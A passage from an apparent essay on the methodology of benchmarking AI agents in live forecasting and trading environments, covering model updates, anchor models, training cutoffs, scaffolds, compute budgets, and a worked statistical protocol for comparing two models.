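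The adjustment for market questions also assumes that prices stay equally accurate over the years. If better forecasters start trading and prices improve, an agent of unchanged ability will appear to get worse. For dataset questions, the groups of forecasters have to overlap. If nobody answered both the 2024 and the 2026 questions, an evaluator could not tell from the data whether the questions were harder or the forecasters were weaker.

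Good Judgment objects that comparisons between superforecasters and current models are extrapolated, because the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and the models now answer different ones. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the superforecasters' lead on market questions, which is extrapolated in the same way.

### Models that change or disappear

A developer can change the model behind a name without telling its users. Liu could access GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra only under undated names, so a later run might have used a different model. To test whether a stricter instruction would reduce false discoveries, Liu therefore repeated both models' runs without the instruction, alternating them with the runs that included it.

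Sol originally claimed to find a signal in 16% of the 110 datasets that had none, and in 20% of them in the later runs. Terra's rate went from 44% to 41%. These figures show no sign of a large change but can't exclude a moderate one. If we ignore that both sets of runs used the same datasets, the 95% confidence interval for Sol's change is about −7 to +14 percentage points. With the stricter instruction, however, Sol's rate fell to zero, a much larger change than a model update between the two sets of runs is likely to have caused.

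Testers in a live environment can do something similar by keeping a small set of resettable tasks and giving them to every model at the start and end of each window. A sudden change in a model's score suggests an update. If the developer announces an update in the middle of a window, it is simplest to treat the new version as a new model from the next window.

Developers also retire models, and a retired model can't be an anchor for the next entrant. Testers can link models through a chain, where the first anchor overlaps with a second and the second with a third, but the error grows with each link. If each link has a standard error of 1.6 points, a comparison through three independent links has a standard error of √3 × 1.6, or about 2.8 points.

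An open-weight model is a safer anchor because testers can keep a copy and run it for years. But its knowledge ages, so it may forecast next year's events worse than this year's, even if both are equally difficult. The adjustment would then treat the anchor's decline as a rise in difficulty and give newer models too much credit. Giving the anchor current news reduces this problem, and combining the anchor with a fixed rule or a market price helps reveal it.

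### Cutoffs, tools and budgets

Two models tested in the same live window usually have different training cutoffs. Neither model's training data can include the outcomes, but the model with the later cutoff has data on more recent events. This advantage should count in the score when someone is choosing a model to use today, but it distorts comparisons of how well the models reason. Testers can reduce the distortion by giving both models the same recent news. In a replay, the model with the later cutoff may also have been trained on the outcomes.

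Evaluators must also choose whether to give every model the same tools. Most trading studies test models rather than agents, as Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *When Agents Trade*. Using one scaffold for every model shows which model works best in that scaffold. If developers supply their own scaffolds, the results show which complete agent works best, but a win may be due to better search or more careful rules for placing orders rather than a better model.

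A score also depends on how much compute the agent may use. In a September 2026 study of coding agents, Arena tested 21 combinations of models and scaffolds and found that the scaffold can greatly change the cost even when success rates are similar. In forecasting, BLF normally averages five attempts at each question, and Murphy found that more attempts made it more accurate. An agent that makes only one attempt is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to its model.

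Giving every model the same reasoning setting doesn't solve this, because "high" means different things to different developers, as Liu points out. In Alpha Arena's first season, every model except Qwen3-Max used its highest reasoning setting, and Qwen3-Max won. Testers can instead set the same limit in dollars or minutes per decision, whichever matters more to the eventual user, and publish how much each agent used.

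Counting the cost of model calls can change which models made a profit. A model that makes a decision every two and a half minutes for 17 days makes about 10,000 calls. At a hypothetical five cents per call, the calls would cost about $500, slightly more than DeepSeek's profit of $489.

### A protocol for two models

A tester comparing how well models A and B trade over two-week periods first writes down the scoring method, the exact time for valuing the accounts, the fees, the prompts, the spending limit and the number of periods. Fixing the number of periods in advance matters because a tester who checks the results after each one and stops as soon as one model is significantly ahead will too often declare a winner between equally good models.

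In each window, both models start at the same moment with the same sum in new accounts. The tester can't repeat a live fortnight, but can open two or three accounts per model at the start and run them in parallel, as long as the accounts are too small to affect prices or each other. A simple fund and one or two anchors also trade in every window, so the tester can compare a model released next year with today's models.

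At the end, the tester averages the returns of each model's accounts in each window and subtracts B's average from A's. Suppose the differences in ten windows are +9, −4, +6, +1, −6, +10, +3, −1, +7 and 0 points. Their average is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 5.4, so the standard error is 5.4/√10, or 1.7. With only ten windows, the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, or −1.4 to 6.4. Model A is probably better, but B could still be the better model. If the true difference is 2.5 points, the tester would need about 37 windows, or 17 months, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

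A coding test has tasks instead of windows. The tasks also differ in difficulty and suit some models more than others, but a tester can run all 500 in SWE-bench Verified without waiting for new ones to arise.

| Step | Live environment | Resettable task |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the agents | Record exact versions, prompts, tools and spending limits, and check for updates in every window | Record the same details once |
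| Start | Open new, equal accounts at the same moment | Restore the same saved state |
| Repeat | At least ten separate windows, with one to three parallel runs in each | All tasks, with several runs of each |
| Add references | A simple strategy and one or two anchors in every window | Optional |
| Check the score | Value every account at the same time, after fees | Check a sample of passes and failures by hand |
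| Compare | One difference per window, with neighbouring windows grouped if they resemble each other | One difference per task, with related tasks grouped |
| Add a later model | Start new windows, or compare through anchors with a larger error | Run it on the original tasks |
| Time needed | About five months for ten fortnights | Hours or days |
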